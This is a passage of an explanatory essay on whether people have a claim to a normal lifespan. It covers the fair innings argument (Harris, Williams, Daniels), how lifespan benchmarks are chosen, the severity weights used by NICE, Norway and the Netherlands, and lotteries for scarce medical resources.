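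Compensating people does not by itself mean they have consented. Feinberg's hiker owes the owner for the furniture because the owner never agreed to its burning. If the operator sent every resident £60 a year, it would likewise be compensating them for an infringement they had not agreed to. Residents could consent by accepting an offer they were free to refuse, as a miner accepts a higher wage for dangerous work, but the soot would also reach those who refused. If 1% of residents refused and faced the average risk, the plant would kill one of them about every five years. The operator could come closer to real consent by telling residents their individual risks and paying the full cost of moving for anyone who wanted to leave, though a woman of 80 might lose her neighbours and her doctor by moving.

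A vote would show how many people accept the plant, and it would be a fairer way to decide than a private deal between the operator and a minister. But it could not waive the claims of those who voted against. If 60% voted for the licence and everyone faced the same risk, an average of 8 of the 20 people killed each year would have voted no. In fact, residents aged 80 bear most of the risk, so younger voters could approve a plant whose dangers they would not face for decades.

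## Deciding whether anyone has a claim to a normal lifespan

The woman who died at 40 of an undetectable heart condition had nobody to sue, and she had not agreed to give up any years. If other people owed her more time, it was for a reason that would apply to anyone, such as a general claim to a normal lifespan. The best-known argument for that claim is the *fair innings argument*, named after a player's turn to bat in cricket. According to this argument, people who have not yet reached a normal lifespan have a stronger claim to life-prolonging help than people who have.

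### Harris's two arguments

In *The Value of Life*, Harris presented both the fair innings argument and an opposing one, which he called anti-ageist. According to the anti-ageist argument, every dying person stands to lose the rest of their life. Hardly anyone knows how long that will be, and each person has only one life. So a man of 70 who badly wants to live has as much at stake, from his own point of view, as a girl of 17, and a rescuer who leaves either of them behind because of their age commits the same injustice.

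Harris imagined a fire that traps students in a lecture theatre when rescuers have time to save only twenty. If the students were all in their mid-twenties, few people would want the rescuers to shout "youngest first!" He thought the rule would be just as invidious if their ages ranged from 17 to 55. He also applied the argument to people who are already dying. If rescuers pass over an accident victim because he has cancer and only six months to live, they add a second misfortune because of the first.

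On the deprivation account, the 17-year-old girl would lose far more than the 70-year-old man. Harris could accept this and still deny that rescuers should act on it, because his argument is about respecting people's wish to live, and neither wants to live more than the other.

Many people nevertheless feel it is unfair when someone who has had eighty good years gets the last hospital place and a 25-year-old dies. To capture this feeling, Harris supposed that a fair share of life is seventy years. On this view, everyone below that age has an equal claim to the chance of reaching it. Anyone above it has already had their entitlement, and any further years are a bonus that others may cancel when necessary to help someone else reach seventy.

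The argument runs into difficulty when two people have both lived less than the fair span. Suppose that patients aged 30 and 40 need the same dialysis place. The argument gives them equal claims, so the hospital should toss a coin. But the younger patient can reply that 40 years looks like a much more reasonable span than 30, and that fairness should give her the chance of the extra ten. A patient of 20 could use the same reasoning against her, and a still younger patient could use it against the 20-year-old, until the fair span has shrunk to almost nothing and the hospital always saves the younger patient.

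Harris considered a reply that compares life to running a mile. Suppose most people need seven minutes to run a mile, and an official allows one runner three minutes and another four. The runner with four minutes has not had a fairer chance, because neither could finish. If it takes about seventy years to get what life has to offer, dying at 40 may likewise be no fairer than dying at 30. Harris thought this reply had some force, but that people also value the part of life they do get, and a woman who dies at 40 may have seen her children start school.

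Harris at first accepted a limited version of the fair innings argument. Doctors who can save only one of two patients may save the younger if all reasonable people would agree that one is old, or nearly old, and the other is not. In every other case they should ignore age and choose arbitrarily. In his dialysis example, this version favours the 40-year-old mother over the 70-year-old widower, because both would suffer the injustice of losing the rest of their lives, but only she would also miss a fair innings. According to Holm, Harris later rejected the fair innings argument completely and defended strict indifference to age.

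### Williams's version

Williams made the claim broader and easier to measure. In 1997 he described an entitlement to a normal span of *health*, so the quality of the years counts as well as their number. On his version, the claim concerns how a person's whole life turns out, so treating someone who will die at 30 exactly like every other patient does not satisfy it.

Harris treated everyone who falls short alike, whether they die at 20 or at 40. Williams instead took average life expectancy at birth as the benchmark and thought that the injustice grows with the number of years a person falls short of it, as Thébaut, Weil-Dubuc and Wittwer (2022) explain in *The Philosophical Justifications of the “Fair Innings Argument” and Related Controversies*. If the benchmark is 80, someone who dies at 20 falls short by 60 years and someone who dies at 40 by 40, so the person dying at 20 has the stronger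 claim.

A planner who only wants to add as many years as possible will already tend to favour the young, who usually have more years to gain. Williams's version favours them even when the gains are equal, as when a treatment would add five years to the life of either a 40-year-old or an 80-year-old. He knew that this would count against people like him, and wrote that it "calls for self-restraint by us elderly" (quoted in *One and done?*), especially those who have enjoyed good health all their lives.

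### Why a normal span might matter

Thébaut and colleagues object that Harris and Williams are too quick to infer injustice from misfortune. If every misfortune were an injustice, nobody could satisfy the demands of justice, so we need a theory of justice to tell which misfortunes are unjust. Philosophers have offered several such theories, and applying them to a single case helps to compare them.

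Suppose a woman will die at 30, and a man at 80, unless they get a drug that would give either of them ten more years. There is only enough for one of them, and the normal lifespan is 75.

| Basis of the claim | The woman who would die at 30 | The man who would die at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to go on living (anti-ageist) | As strong as his | As strong as hers |
| Equal lifespans | Stronger, because helping her narrows the gap | Weaker, because helping him widens it |
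| Sufficiency | Has priority, being below the span | Has no claim to the span, having passed it |
| Prudent planning over a life | Stronger, under a rule both had reason to accept | Weaker, but the rule protected him when he was young |
| Natural lifespan | Full claim to treatment | Claim to relief of suffering only |
| Capability to live a life of normal length | The government owes her help, whatever others have | The government has already met this claim |
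| Complete life | Strong, since she has probably had too little time | Depends on how he has lived |

An egalitarian may think that people should live equally long lives. Giving the woman the drug would narrow the gap between the two patients' lifespans from 50 years to 40, but so would killing the man at 70, which would help nobody. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Wagland, in *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, notes that a demand for equal lifespans might seem to require forced euthanasia for people who had lived beyond their share. He thinks people should instead have a claim to the means of living, chiefly medical care, and that once everyone has had an equal opportunity to reach a normal lifespan, it does not matter that some people outlive others.

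An egalitarian can also care about people's opportunities for well-being. Thébaut and colleagues suggest that time is a reasonable measure of these opportunities, because people have to be alive to have well-being and nobody can find out how much a dead person would have had.

*Sufficientarians* hold that what matters is that everyone has enough. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, calls the fair innings argument the first sufficientarian theory about health care. A sufficientarian has no reason to resent people who live to 95. But the view can recommend strange choices if the aim is for as many people as possible to reach the span. If the woman's rival would die at 72 without the drug and live past 75 with it, that aim favors giving it to him, because ten more years would take her only to 40.

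Wagland thinks the most plausible version gives people below the span priority over people who have reached it. This does not decide between the woman and the man of 72, because both are below it. Comparing their shortfalls, as Williams does, would favor the woman, since hers is 45 years and his is 3.

### The prudent planner

In *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed that people think of the young and the old as stages of one life rather than as rivals. A society can then divide care between age groups as one person would spread care over her own life. On this view, an age limit on dialysis differs from a rule excluding women because anyone who lives long enough will be on both sides of the age limit.

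Brauer (2008), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels’ Just health*, lists the conditions under which Daniels's planner chooses. She does not know her age or her own view of what makes a life good, though she knows that view may change. She cares equally about her well-being at every age and has to plan for each stage of life as if she will live through it. Daniels adapted the idea from John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their own position in society.

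Daniels expected the planner to reserve some life-extending treatments for her younger years, to give herself the best chance of a normal lifespan. He thought she would also keep money for care that makes old age bearable, even if she had to give up some treatments that would prolong her life.

Prudence alone may not lead to this plan. Suppose that a health service can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. Out of every 1,000 people, 20 will get a fatal illness at 30, and one programme would give each of them 45 more years. The other programme would give 5 more years to each of the 400 who will get a fatal illness at 80. The average gain for a planner who might be any of the 1,000 is

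- programme for the young: 20 × 45 ÷ 1,000 = 0.9 years
- programme for the old: 400 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 2 years

The programme for the old therefore adds more to her expected life, but only the programme for the young raises her chance of reaching 75, by two percentage points. A planner who prefers the programme for the young must think that reaching a normal lifespan matters for some reason besides its effect on life expectancy.

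Brauer doubts that planners who do not know their own values could agree on such things. Someone who believes in reincarnation might give up later years for more care in her youth, while someone who believes his life is in God's hands might refuse to risk shortening it. Daniels came to accept part of this criticism, writing in *Just Health* (2008) that he had underestimated how much people disagree about priorities at different stages of life, and that a fair public process would have to supplement prudence. According to Thébaut and colleagues, he also came to think that the fair innings argument relies on one view of the good life among many, and that a society may adopt the argument after proper deliberation but justice does not require it to.

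The argument also depends on the rules staying much the same for a lifetime. If a health service introduced an age limit tomorrow, people who are now 80 would lose care in old age without having had the better care in youth that was meant to make up for it.

### Natural lifespans, capabilities and complete lives

In *Setting Limits* (1987), the bioethicist Daniel Callahan defined a natural lifespan as one in which a person has, on the whole, achieved life's possibilities, so that death is sad but acceptable. He thought most people reach it by their late seventies or early eighties, and that medicine should then relieve suffering and stop "resisting death". Harris's limited version applies only when doctors have to choose between patients, but Callahan's rule would deny the man of 80 the publicly funded drug even if nobody else needed it. Calling a lifespan natural does little to justify such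 a rule, since death in infancy was common for most of human history and nobody concludes that medicine should have left infants to die.

Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, things people should be able to do or be, and holds that governments owe every citizen a threshold level of each. The first is being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length. Since the threshold is the same for everyone, the woman's claim does not depend on how long the man has lived. Savulescu quotes another passage, in which Nussbaum observes that an unexpected death can make years of preparation, such as professional training, futile. By that reasoning, a death at 30 would be worse than a death at 5, although the child falls further short of a normal lifespan.

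In *Healthspan extension, completeness of life and justice*, Masny defines a complete life as one with enough of all the basic ingredients of well-being, such as achievements, loving relationships, contributions to society, recognition and pleasure. Age matters on this view because those things take time. A man of 80 who has spent his life in poverty may still lack several of them, while a very fortunate woman of 50 may have them all.

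### Doubts about counting years

Rivlin (2000) concluded, in *Why the fair innings argument is not persuasive*, that the arguments for a fair innings do not stand up to scrutiny. He asked whether the idea of a fair share makes sense in health care, and why people who appeal to fairness usually mention only the length of a life. Wagland's version of the argument answers part of this, because governments do share out medical care, though they cannot share out years.

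The point about length is harder to answer. Williams had accepted it, and in a later paper, *Inequalities in Health and Intergenerational Equity* (1999), he again argued that length alone is not enough to judge whether someone has had a fair innings. On his version, a woman who has lived 70 years at an average health score of 0.5 has had 35 QALYs, while a healthy man of 40 has had 40. She may therefore have the stronger claim, although she is 30 years older.

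Lives can also go badly in ways other than poor health. Wagland gives the example of an old woman who has had a hard life and received 200 units of society's resources, and a much younger man who has received 350. A rule based on years lived would save the man. It would also save a young man who had ruined his health ahead of an old woman who had looked after hers. A defender of the rule can reply that age is easy to check and that hospitals should not investigate their patients' pasts. This is a good reason to use age in a public rule, but it does not justify telling the old woman that she has had her share.

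One difficulty with a sharp cut-off is that, if the normal span is 75, a man who will die at 74 has a claim to more time and a man who will die at 76 has none. Basing the strength of a claim on how many years a person falls short makes the change gradual, because the man who will die at 74 falls short by only one year. But it also puts a 30-year-old ahead of a 40-year-old, which Harris considered invidious.

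In a survey about ventilators that Savulescu describes, the public strongly supported saving the younger person even when both patients would gain the same number of years. For example, doctors might be able to give 20 more years to either a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old. He adds that people in some societies, such as those of East Asia, show no preference for the young. If priority always goes to the younger person, newborns come before everyone else, but Dworkin and McMahan both gave reasons to doubt that an infant loses the most by dying.

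A person's present age is also an unreliable guide to how much life they will have had. Suppose a 30-year-old has a disease that will kill him at 74, and a 60-year-old will die this year. Going by present age, the 30-year-old comes first, even though he would die 14 years older than the other patient. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* therefore argues that what matters is the age at which a patient would die without treatment. The paper quotes Kappel and Sandøe, who compared putting older patients first to "giving money to the rich instead of the poor". Age can also overstate how much life someone has had. If a woman of 50 has spent 20 years unconscious, she has had about 30 years of the kind of life most people care about.

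Biological age, meaning how far a body has aged, helps doctors predict who will survive intensive care. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* (2025) found only a moderate correlation between biological and chronological age. The paper argues that chronological age still matters for fairness, at least if society should give everyone the opportunity for an equally good and long life.

Another objection concerns respect. Wagland reports Geoffrey Cupit's argument that people have the same moral status throughout their lives, so treating a woman worse at 80 than at 30 wrongs her even if everyone gets the same treatment at 80. If everyone had to spend their eighties as servants, people would be treated equally over their whole lives, but few would call that society just. Daniels could reply that no prudent planner would choose servitude, but one might well choose more medical care at 30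 and less at 80.

### Whether bad luck is enough, and who owes the help

Rivlin also distinguished what is unfair from what is merely unfortunate. If a claim is something others owe a person to weigh, bad luck alone cannot leave it unmet. Nobody could have weighed the heart condition of the woman who died at 40, because nobody could have found it. But if a £50 scan would have found it and her health service had refused to offer one, her bad luck would have given her a claim to help, and the service might have wronged her by ignoring that claim.

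Williams's version fits this case awkwardly because he judged fairness by how lives turn out. With a benchmark of 80, the woman's shortfall is 40 years whether or not a scan existed. He could say that her shortfall gives society a reason to look for ways to prevent such deaths, even if nobody has wronged her yet.

Masny goes further and argues that justice can require a society to develop new treatments. If so, the fact that no doctor could have saved the woman does not quite settle the matter, because a country that had spent more on research might have had a test. But enough research might have prevented almost any death, so a claim this broad comes close to demanding unlimited research. A more modest claim is that research budgets should give proper weight to conditions that kill people young.

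The claim holds mainly against the state, since few individuals could provide a lifetime of medical care, and citizens share the cost through their taxes. *Can health justice be measured?*, a 2026 paper, similarly interprets Rawls's and Daniels's theory as requiring institutions to secure fair opportunities. The measures it associates with the theory include access to services, unmet medical needs and protection from medical costs. A country could do well on all of them even if some of its citizens died young from untreatable conditions.

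The woman has no special claim against the man of 80. He did nothing wrong by living so long or by wanting the drug, and he owes her no more than other taxpayers do. He also keeps his right not to be killed. Harris insisted that the fair innings argument applies only when someone has to choose between lives. The plant's operator cannot use it to excuse the deaths of the 16 residents aged 80, because nobody else needs them to die in order to reach 75.

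### How long a normal span is

The choice of benchmark affects who has a claim. If the normal span is 70, the plant's 4 younger victims each year lose 120 years of normal life between them, because each dies at 40 and would otherwise have lived to at least 70. If the span is 75 or 80, they lose 140 or 160. The 16 older victims, who die at 80, lose no years of normal life at any of these figures. But if the span is 85, they lose 80 years between them, since each would have lived from 80 to 85.

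The benchmark can matter outside health care too. *Is Public Health Environmentally Sustainable?*, published in 2025, asks how to divide a sustainable environmental budget among people. It suggests that fairness may favour giving each person a share for a whole life instead of a share for every year. A lifetime share would give priority to the years within a normal span.

Life expectancy at birth is the most common benchmark, but infant deaths distort it. In the earlier example, where three babies in ten die at birth and life expectancy is 49, a man who dies at 50 has passed the benchmark, although everyone else who survived birth will live to 70. If better midwifery halved the deaths at birth, life expectancy would rise to 59.5, and the same man would fall nine and a half years short of it without any change in his own life.

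The benchmark also changes between generations. According to MacLean, American life expectancy has risen by more than thirty years since 1900, so it was below 50 then. An American born in 1900 who died at 60 had outlived the average for his birth year but not the average when he died. Farrant (2008), in *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans*, therefore thinks life expectancy at birth is a poor basis for sharing out care across generations. Hazra, Gulliford and Rudisill (2017), in *‘Fair innings’ in the face of ageing and demographic change*, raise a similar concern and argue that rising longevity supports a stronger stand against ageism. They note that the world already had 125 million people aged 80 or over, and that the United Nations expected that number to triple by 2050.

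Farrant prefers the idea that human life has a biological limit, set by ageing. This would give everyone the same benchmark, wherever and whenever they were born. But he points out that if medicine can slow ageing, the limit depends on how good the medicine is. The fair innings argument could then no longer justify denying anyone care for having outlived the normal span. Setting the limit at the greatest age people can reach creates another problem. If that age is 115, the woman who would die at 30 and the man who would die at 80 both fall far short, and he has a claim to 35 more years.

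A fixed figure doesn't change over time, but someone has to choose it. Harris used the biblical seventy years, and Savulescu suggests that the figure today might be 80 or 85. Harris also discussed a proposal by Donald Gould, who counted only deaths between the ages of 1 and 70 when setting health priorities for Denmark. Denmark lost 264,000 life-years a year to those deaths, including 80,000 to accidents and suicides, and Gould concluded that there would be no money to prolong the life of a sick man of 82. Harris replied that years gained after 70 also count. If Denmark had enough people in their seventies, a simple treatment that gave each of them one extra year could save more life-years than all of Gould's priorities.

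The standard also depends on whose average is used. If a man in Somalia dies at 55, he has had more than his due by the national life expectancy of 51, but has died nearly 25 years early by the American figure of 79.6. Using world life expectancy, which is about 73, would at least avoid telling people in poor countries that they are entitled to less. But it would then be unclear who has to meet the claim when a poor country cannot. Daniels's theory does not resolve this, because he defined normal opportunities relative to a particular society.

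The benchmarks would diverge if medicine lengthened life. For example, a new treatment might slow ageing and give everyone in the United States twenty more years, but reach only one newborn in eight worldwide.

| Benchmark | Today | With the treatment | How a death at 80 would then compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| American life expectancy | 79.6 | 99.6 | 19.6 years short |
| World life expectancy | 73 | 75.5 | 4.5 years past |
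| Fixed figure | 75 | 75 | 5 years past |
| Biological limit | 115 (assumed) | Unknown | No answer |

An American who died at 80 without the treatment would be nearly twenty years short by the national standard, although he had lived as long as his parents could have hoped to. Counting him as short is reasonable if somebody refused him the treatment, but harder to accept if he was already dying when it appeared. A fixed figure has the opposite fault, because in a country where nearly everyone lived to 100, a health service could let people die at 76 on the grounds that they had passed an age their grandparents found generous.

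### Whether anyone has a claim to more than the normal span

Masny and MacLean both start from the idea of a full or complete life, but they draw almost opposite conclusions about lengthening life. Masny imagines a technology that adds at least twenty healthy years, which he calls healthspan extension. He argues that justice requires a society to give everyone sufficient opportunities for a complete life, that many people now lack them, and that extra healthy years would greatly help. He concludes that people owe it to one another to develop the technology and make it available to everyone, and that high cost alone does not excuse them.

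His main examples are disadvantaged people. A warehouse worker who moves items from one container to another all day has little chance of achieving much at work and little time or money to do so elsewhere. Many people also have to choose between raising children and pursuing a demanding career, since few women have children after 40. With twenty more healthy years, they could do one after the other. They could also work shorter hours, save for an education, or recover from an accident or a bad marriage.

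Seneca thought that life is long enough for people who do not waste it. Masny answers that justice concerns opportunities, so it does not matter much if some people waste theirs. Another objection is that the standard for a complete life would rise with the healthspan, leaving everyone as far from it as before. Masny replies that people do not lower the standard for short lives. Someone who dies at 20 having achieved very little has not had a complete life, even if 20 years allow for little more. A third objection is that the real problem is poverty. Masny agrees that governments should fight poverty, but he sees no reason to withhold a partial remedy until they succeed.

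MacLean argues that once people can expect to reach about eighty, longer lives have no social value in themselves. He distinguishes between goals that give people a reason to go on living and pleasures they want only if they are going to be alive anyway. For example, he had wanted all his life to see St Petersburg, where his grandfather was born, so dying before he went would have been bad for him, but one more weekend at the beach would make no difference to the value of his life. He accepts exceptions, such as the still lifes Manet painted in his last weeks, but thinks few people achieve anything comparable in their final years.

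MacLean extends the argument to societies by comparing a world where everyone lives to 80 with one where everyone lives to 100. The longer-lived world has more people with long experience, but the shorter-lived one has more young people and room for more immigrants. He thinks this is the greater advantage, just as universities gain more from hiring new staff than from keeping professors past retirement age. Harris had already noticed that longer lives in a stable population add no life-years to the world, because each person who stays takes the place of someone new.

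MacLean admits that people's idea of a full life depends on how long they expect to live. If medicine raised the usual age of death to 100, dying at 80 might come to seem early. But he argues that people can decide whether to make this change and have no reason to, because 80 years is enough by standards they now find reasonable.

MacLean and Masny disagree less than their conclusions suggest. MacLean stipulates that everyone in both of his worlds has a rich and meaningful life, so his argument has little bearing on a warehouse worker who reaches 80 without one. But the comparison with universities does raise a difficulty for Masny, because some of the goods he lists are scarce, including rewarding jobs and the recognition that comes with them. If the people who hold those jobs also live and work for twenty more years, the warehouse worker may have more time to get one, but fewer may become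 available.

MacLean's argument is weaker when he moves from the value of a life to what a health service should pay for. He holds that a painful toothache takes nothing away from the value of a person's life, but people with toothache still have a good claim to see a dentist. Similarly, a healthy woman of 80 may have a claim to help living to 90, even if the extra years would not make her life as a whole more valuable. Her claim may still be weaker than those of people who will die at 30.

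## Giving priority to patients who would die young

If a woman who will die at 30 has a stronger claim to more life than a man who will die at 80, a health service still has to decide how much stronger. It might put her first only when both would gain the same number of years, or even when he would gain five times as many. The decision takes different forms in drug budgets and intensive care, because a budget can pay for some of what each patient needs, while a ventilator can keep only one of them alive.

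### Weights and shortfalls

An *equity weight* is a number by which planners multiply one person's health gain before adding it to other people's. If the woman's weight is 2 and the man's is 1, a QALY for her counts as much as two for him. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* (Vermeulen and Krabbe, 2018) reports that Williams wanted life-years to count for more when they go to people who would otherwise miss their fair innings. His proposal applies *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, to whole lifetimes.

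Suppose Ann is 25 and Bob is 75, and each has a fatal illness. Without their illnesses, Ann could expect 50 more QALYs and Bob could expect 9. With the treatment now available, Ann will get 4 QALYs and die at about 30, while Bob will get 0.4 and die within the year. If the normal lifespan is 75 years, Ann will die 45 years short of it, and Bob has already reached it.

How large the weights should be depends on how much total health a society would give up to make lifetimes more equal, and medical facts cannot settle that. One simple rule, invented for illustration, would be

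weight = normal span ÷ expected age at death, but never less than 1.

Ann's weight would be 75 ÷ 30 = 2.5 and Bob's would be 1. A drug that gave Ann one QALY would then be worth as much as a drug that gave Bob 2.5 QALYs.

Health services that use weights have mostly avoided asking how long a patient has already lived. They ask what the illness takes away, and they measure it in one of two ways:

absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the illness − QALYs expected with it

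proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the illness

| | QALYs without the illness | QALYs with it | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 25 | 50 | 4 | 46 | 0.92 |
| Bob, 75 | 9 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 0.96 |

Ann's absolute shortfall is more than five times Bob's, but his proportional shortfall is slightly larger. Proportional shortfall is close to Harris's anti-ageist argument, on which everyone facing death stands to lose the rest of their life, because anyone whom an illness would kill at once has a proportional shortfall of 1 at any age. That argument offers some support for putting Bob first, though this may seem perverse when he has so much less to lose.

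Absolute shortfall is closer to the fair innings argument, though it measures only future loss of health. If two women of 40 have the same illness and the same prognosis, they have the same absolute shortfall, even if one of them has been seriously ill since birth. Williams counted the quality of past years, so he would have given that woman priority.

### England's severity weights

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new drugs the National Health Service in England has to provide. For years it had trouble defending refusals to patients close to death. In 2005, local managers in Stoke refused a woman the breast cancer drug Herceptin, then changed their minds after the Health Secretary questioned the decision. Cases like this led NICE to introduce an end-of-life premium in 2009, according to *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*.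 The premium relaxed the usual cost limit for life-extending drugs if patients would otherwise live less than two years.

The premium did not favour people who would die young. Bob would have met the two-year condition, but Ann, with about five years left, would not. The same paper also argues that NICE should have counted the two years from diagnosis, because a month matters most to people who have had little warning and still need to say goodbye and settle their affairs.

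In 2022 NICE replaced its end-of-life premium with a *severity modifier*, a set of weights for patients with large shortfalls. NICE's *Public dialogue on valuing health gains from treating severe conditions* explains that a review had found little evidence that the public values life-extending treatment more highly at the end of life, but stronger evidence that people want to give priority to severe illness in general. OHE, a health economics research group, likewise reports that British studies of public preferences typically found no support for such a premium.

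*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) sets out the cut-offs, which are the same in its September 2026 update. If a patient group's two shortfalls would give different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

| Weight on each QALY gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 | Less than 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
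| 1.7 | At least 18 | At least 0.95 |

Ann gets a weight of 1.7 because her absolute shortfall is 46. Bob's absolute shortfall would give him no extra weight, but his proportional shortfall of 0.96 also gives him 1.7. So the two patients get the same priority, although only Ann will die before reaching a normal lifespan.

The weights make a large difference to what NICE will pay. In April 2026 its usual limit rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. At the top of the new range, a weight of 1.7 allows a drug to cost £59,500 for each unweighted QALY it adds.

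Ann's and Bob's figures leave out discounting. NICE counts a QALY next year as worth 3.5% less than one this year, so a year of health 40 years from now counts for only about a quarter of a year today. Most of what Ann will lose is decades away, so discounting would reduce her absolute shortfall from 46 to roughly 18 or 19, and she would only just keep her weight of 1.7. Bob's proportional shortfall would fall to about 0.945, reducing his weight to 1.2. If his illness left him 0.3 QALYs instead of 0.4, his weight would still be 1.7.

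Someone who believes in a fair innings should find the discounting strange. They object that Ann will never be 50 or 60, but discounting makes those years count for less because they are far away. The reasons for discounting when comparing a drug's costs and benefits may be good, but they don't obviously apply to measuring how much of a normal life somebody will miss.

Even so, the absolute cut-offs favour younger patients. In Wailoo's worked example, the patients are 62 on average and a third are women. Similar people in the general population could expect 11.96 more discounted QALYs, so even an illness that killed the patients at once would not reach the absolute cut-off of 12. In August 2026 NICE adopted new quality-of-life scores, which raise that 11.96 to 12.69. Patients much older than 62 can still qualify only through proportional shortfall. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*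 predicts that the new scores will leave the severity weight unchanged in most appraisals.

The size of the shortfall also depends on the comparison group. NICE compares patients with people of the same age and sex, and women live longer. On the new scores, a woman of 62 can expect 13.1 discounted QALYs and a man 12.5, so an illness that killed both immediately would give her the larger shortfall. Measured against a span of 75 years, both would fall 13 years short. Wailoo also warns that national life expectancy overstates the shortfall for an illness that mostly affects poorer people, because they would have died earlier than average even without it. On Williams's view that would not be an overstatement, because the benchmark is the same for everyone and poverty is one of the reasons people fail to reach it.

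NICE did not intend the severity modifier to expand the drug budget. It spread the extra weight it had given to end-of-life drugs over a wider range of illnesses, and by September 2024, according to NICE, the average weight was very close to the old one. Cancer charities have complained that some drugs that would have qualified for extra weight under the old rules no longer do. NICE has used the modifier in 35% of its decisions on new treatments over two and a half years.

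### Norway and the Netherlands

Vermeulen and Krabbe list Norway and the Netherlands among the countries that consider the severity of an illness, but the two countries measure it in opposite ways.

Norway came close to adopting Williams's idea. In 2014 a commission led by the physician and ethicist Ole Frithjof Norheim proposed giving priority according to how much health patients would lose over their whole lives, including health they had already lost. Critics objected that this would disadvantage old people, and the government did not adopt it. In 2015 another group, led by the health economist Jon Magnussen, recommended absolute shortfall instead, and the government accepted that measure in a white paper the following year. Magnussen's group proposed six bands, with weights rising from 1 for a shortfall below 4 QALYs to 3 for 20 or more.

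The Dutch National Health Care Institute uses proportional shortfall. In 2015 it set out reference values of €20,000 per QALY when the shortfall is low, €50,000 when it is moderate and €80,000 when it is above 0.7.

| Rule | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative weight for a 75-year span | 2.5 | 1 |
| Norway, Magnussen group's bands | 3 | 1.8 |
| Netherlands | Highest band, €80,000 | Highest band, €80,000 |
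| England, without discounting | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Norway's measure gives Ann priority without making her age a criterion. Critics can reply that it still disadvantages old people, since hardly anyone aged 85 has 20 QALYs to lose. The Dutch measure avoids that by using the fraction of expected QALYs lost, but it assigns a shortfall of only 0.57 to an illness that takes 40 of a child's 70 expected QALYs, and 0.9 to one that takes 4.5 of an 85-year-old's 5. The Dutch rule would therefore allow more spending per QALY on the 85-year-old.

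NICE uses whichever of the two measures gives the higher weight. Both kinds of patient can therefore qualify, but the rule often cannot put one ahead of the other. That seems acceptable if the aim is to help everyone with a severe illness, but it is a serious fault if people who would die young have a special claim.

### Tossing a coin for the last bed

When Ann and Bob both need the last bed in intensive care, even a small difference between their weights decides who gets it. If Bob's weight is 1.8 and Ann's is slightly higher, Ann gets the bed and Bob gets nothing. Some philosophers think a lottery would better respect both patients' claims.

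In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagines six strangers who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an even chance of surviving.

Taurek argued that nobody would suffer five deaths if David got the drug. Each of the five would lose one life, as David would otherwise, and Taurek saw no sense in adding up losses that different people bear. He also thought David would do nothing wrong by using the drug himself if he owned it. If David need not think the five deaths worse than his own, Taurek saw no reason why a stranger must.

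On average, the coin saves three people and giving the drug to the five always saves five. A lottery weighted by numbers would give the five a 5 in 6 chance and save an average of

5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1 = 4.33 people.

The usual objection to Taurek starts with two people who need the same dose, where tossing a coin seems right. Suppose a third person arrives who could share the dose with the second. If the doctor still tosses a coin, the third person can complain that her arrival made no difference to what the doctor does, so nobody has taken her claim into account. Taurek's defenders answer that she has the same even chance as the others. The two sides disagree over whether a person's claim requires anything more than an equal chance.

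Taurek's argument is about how many people to save, and it has less force against using age. If he is right, a doctor shouldn't choose Ann on the grounds that saving her would add more years to a total. But the doctor could compare her loss with Bob's and find hers larger. Anyone who still wants to toss the coin needs something like Harris's argument that both patients stand to lose everything they have left.

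When only one patient can have the bed, the hospital cannot satisfy both claims in proportion to their strength. Broome thinks a lottery can partly make up for this by giving each patient a chance of winning in proportion to their claim. But he thinks a lottery is also somewhat unfair, because the patient with the weaker claim may win. He concludes that a lottery is fairer than a direct choice only when the claims are equal or nearly equal.

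The organisers of a weighted lottery must first decide how to measure the strength of each claim, so the lottery does not avoid the dispute over age. If they use absolute shortfall, Ann should have 46 ÷ (46 + 8.6), or 84%, of the chances. If they use proportional shortfall, she should have 49%.

*We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* disputes the claim that lotteries are quick and easy, arguing that ranking two patients is often simpler than working out exactly how much their claims differ. The paper also argues that ties are rare, so a lottery that only breaks ties would seldom be needed.

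The paper's most important objection is to the idea that a chance of treatment partly satisfies a patient's claim to it. A patient who has a 49% chance in a lottery and loses gets no treatment and dies all the same. Counting the chance as a good in addition to the treatment it might have brought is double counting. Defenders of lotteries reply that it is unfair to give a patient no chance when her claim is only slightly weaker than the winner's. The paper's response is that this assumes what they need to prove, and that nobody has explained how small the difference must be for a lottery to be fairer than a direct choice.

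The objection succeeds where doctors can tell that one claim is clearly stronger, but it is less convincing where they can't. Two patients of 34 and 36 with similar injuries may differ in life expectancy by less than the error in any doctor's estimate, and a lottery at least keeps the doctor's prejudices from deciding. The paper suggests hiding irrelevant details from the people who choose, but that would not help if the remaining details didn't show whose claim was stronger. The paper also takes no position on which factors make a claim strong, so it gives no particular support to Ann's claim over Bob's.

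Drawing lots can also hide a difference that matters. *One and done?* discusses patients competing for a kidney when one of them has already had a transplant. A lottery or a waiting list treats them alike if they are equally ill now, but the paper argues that a lottery does not make their claims equal, and that the kidney should go to the patient who has never had a transplant. The fair innings argument makes a similar objection about the years each patient has already lived.

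### The complete lives system

In 2009 the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed the *complete lives system* in The Lancet. Under this system, doctors should favour younger patients and those who would live longer after treatment, save as many lives as possible, and use a lottery when patients are otherwise similar. In a public health emergency, they may also favour people who can save others, such as nurses. The proposal rejects both treating patients in order of arrival and always treating the sickest first.

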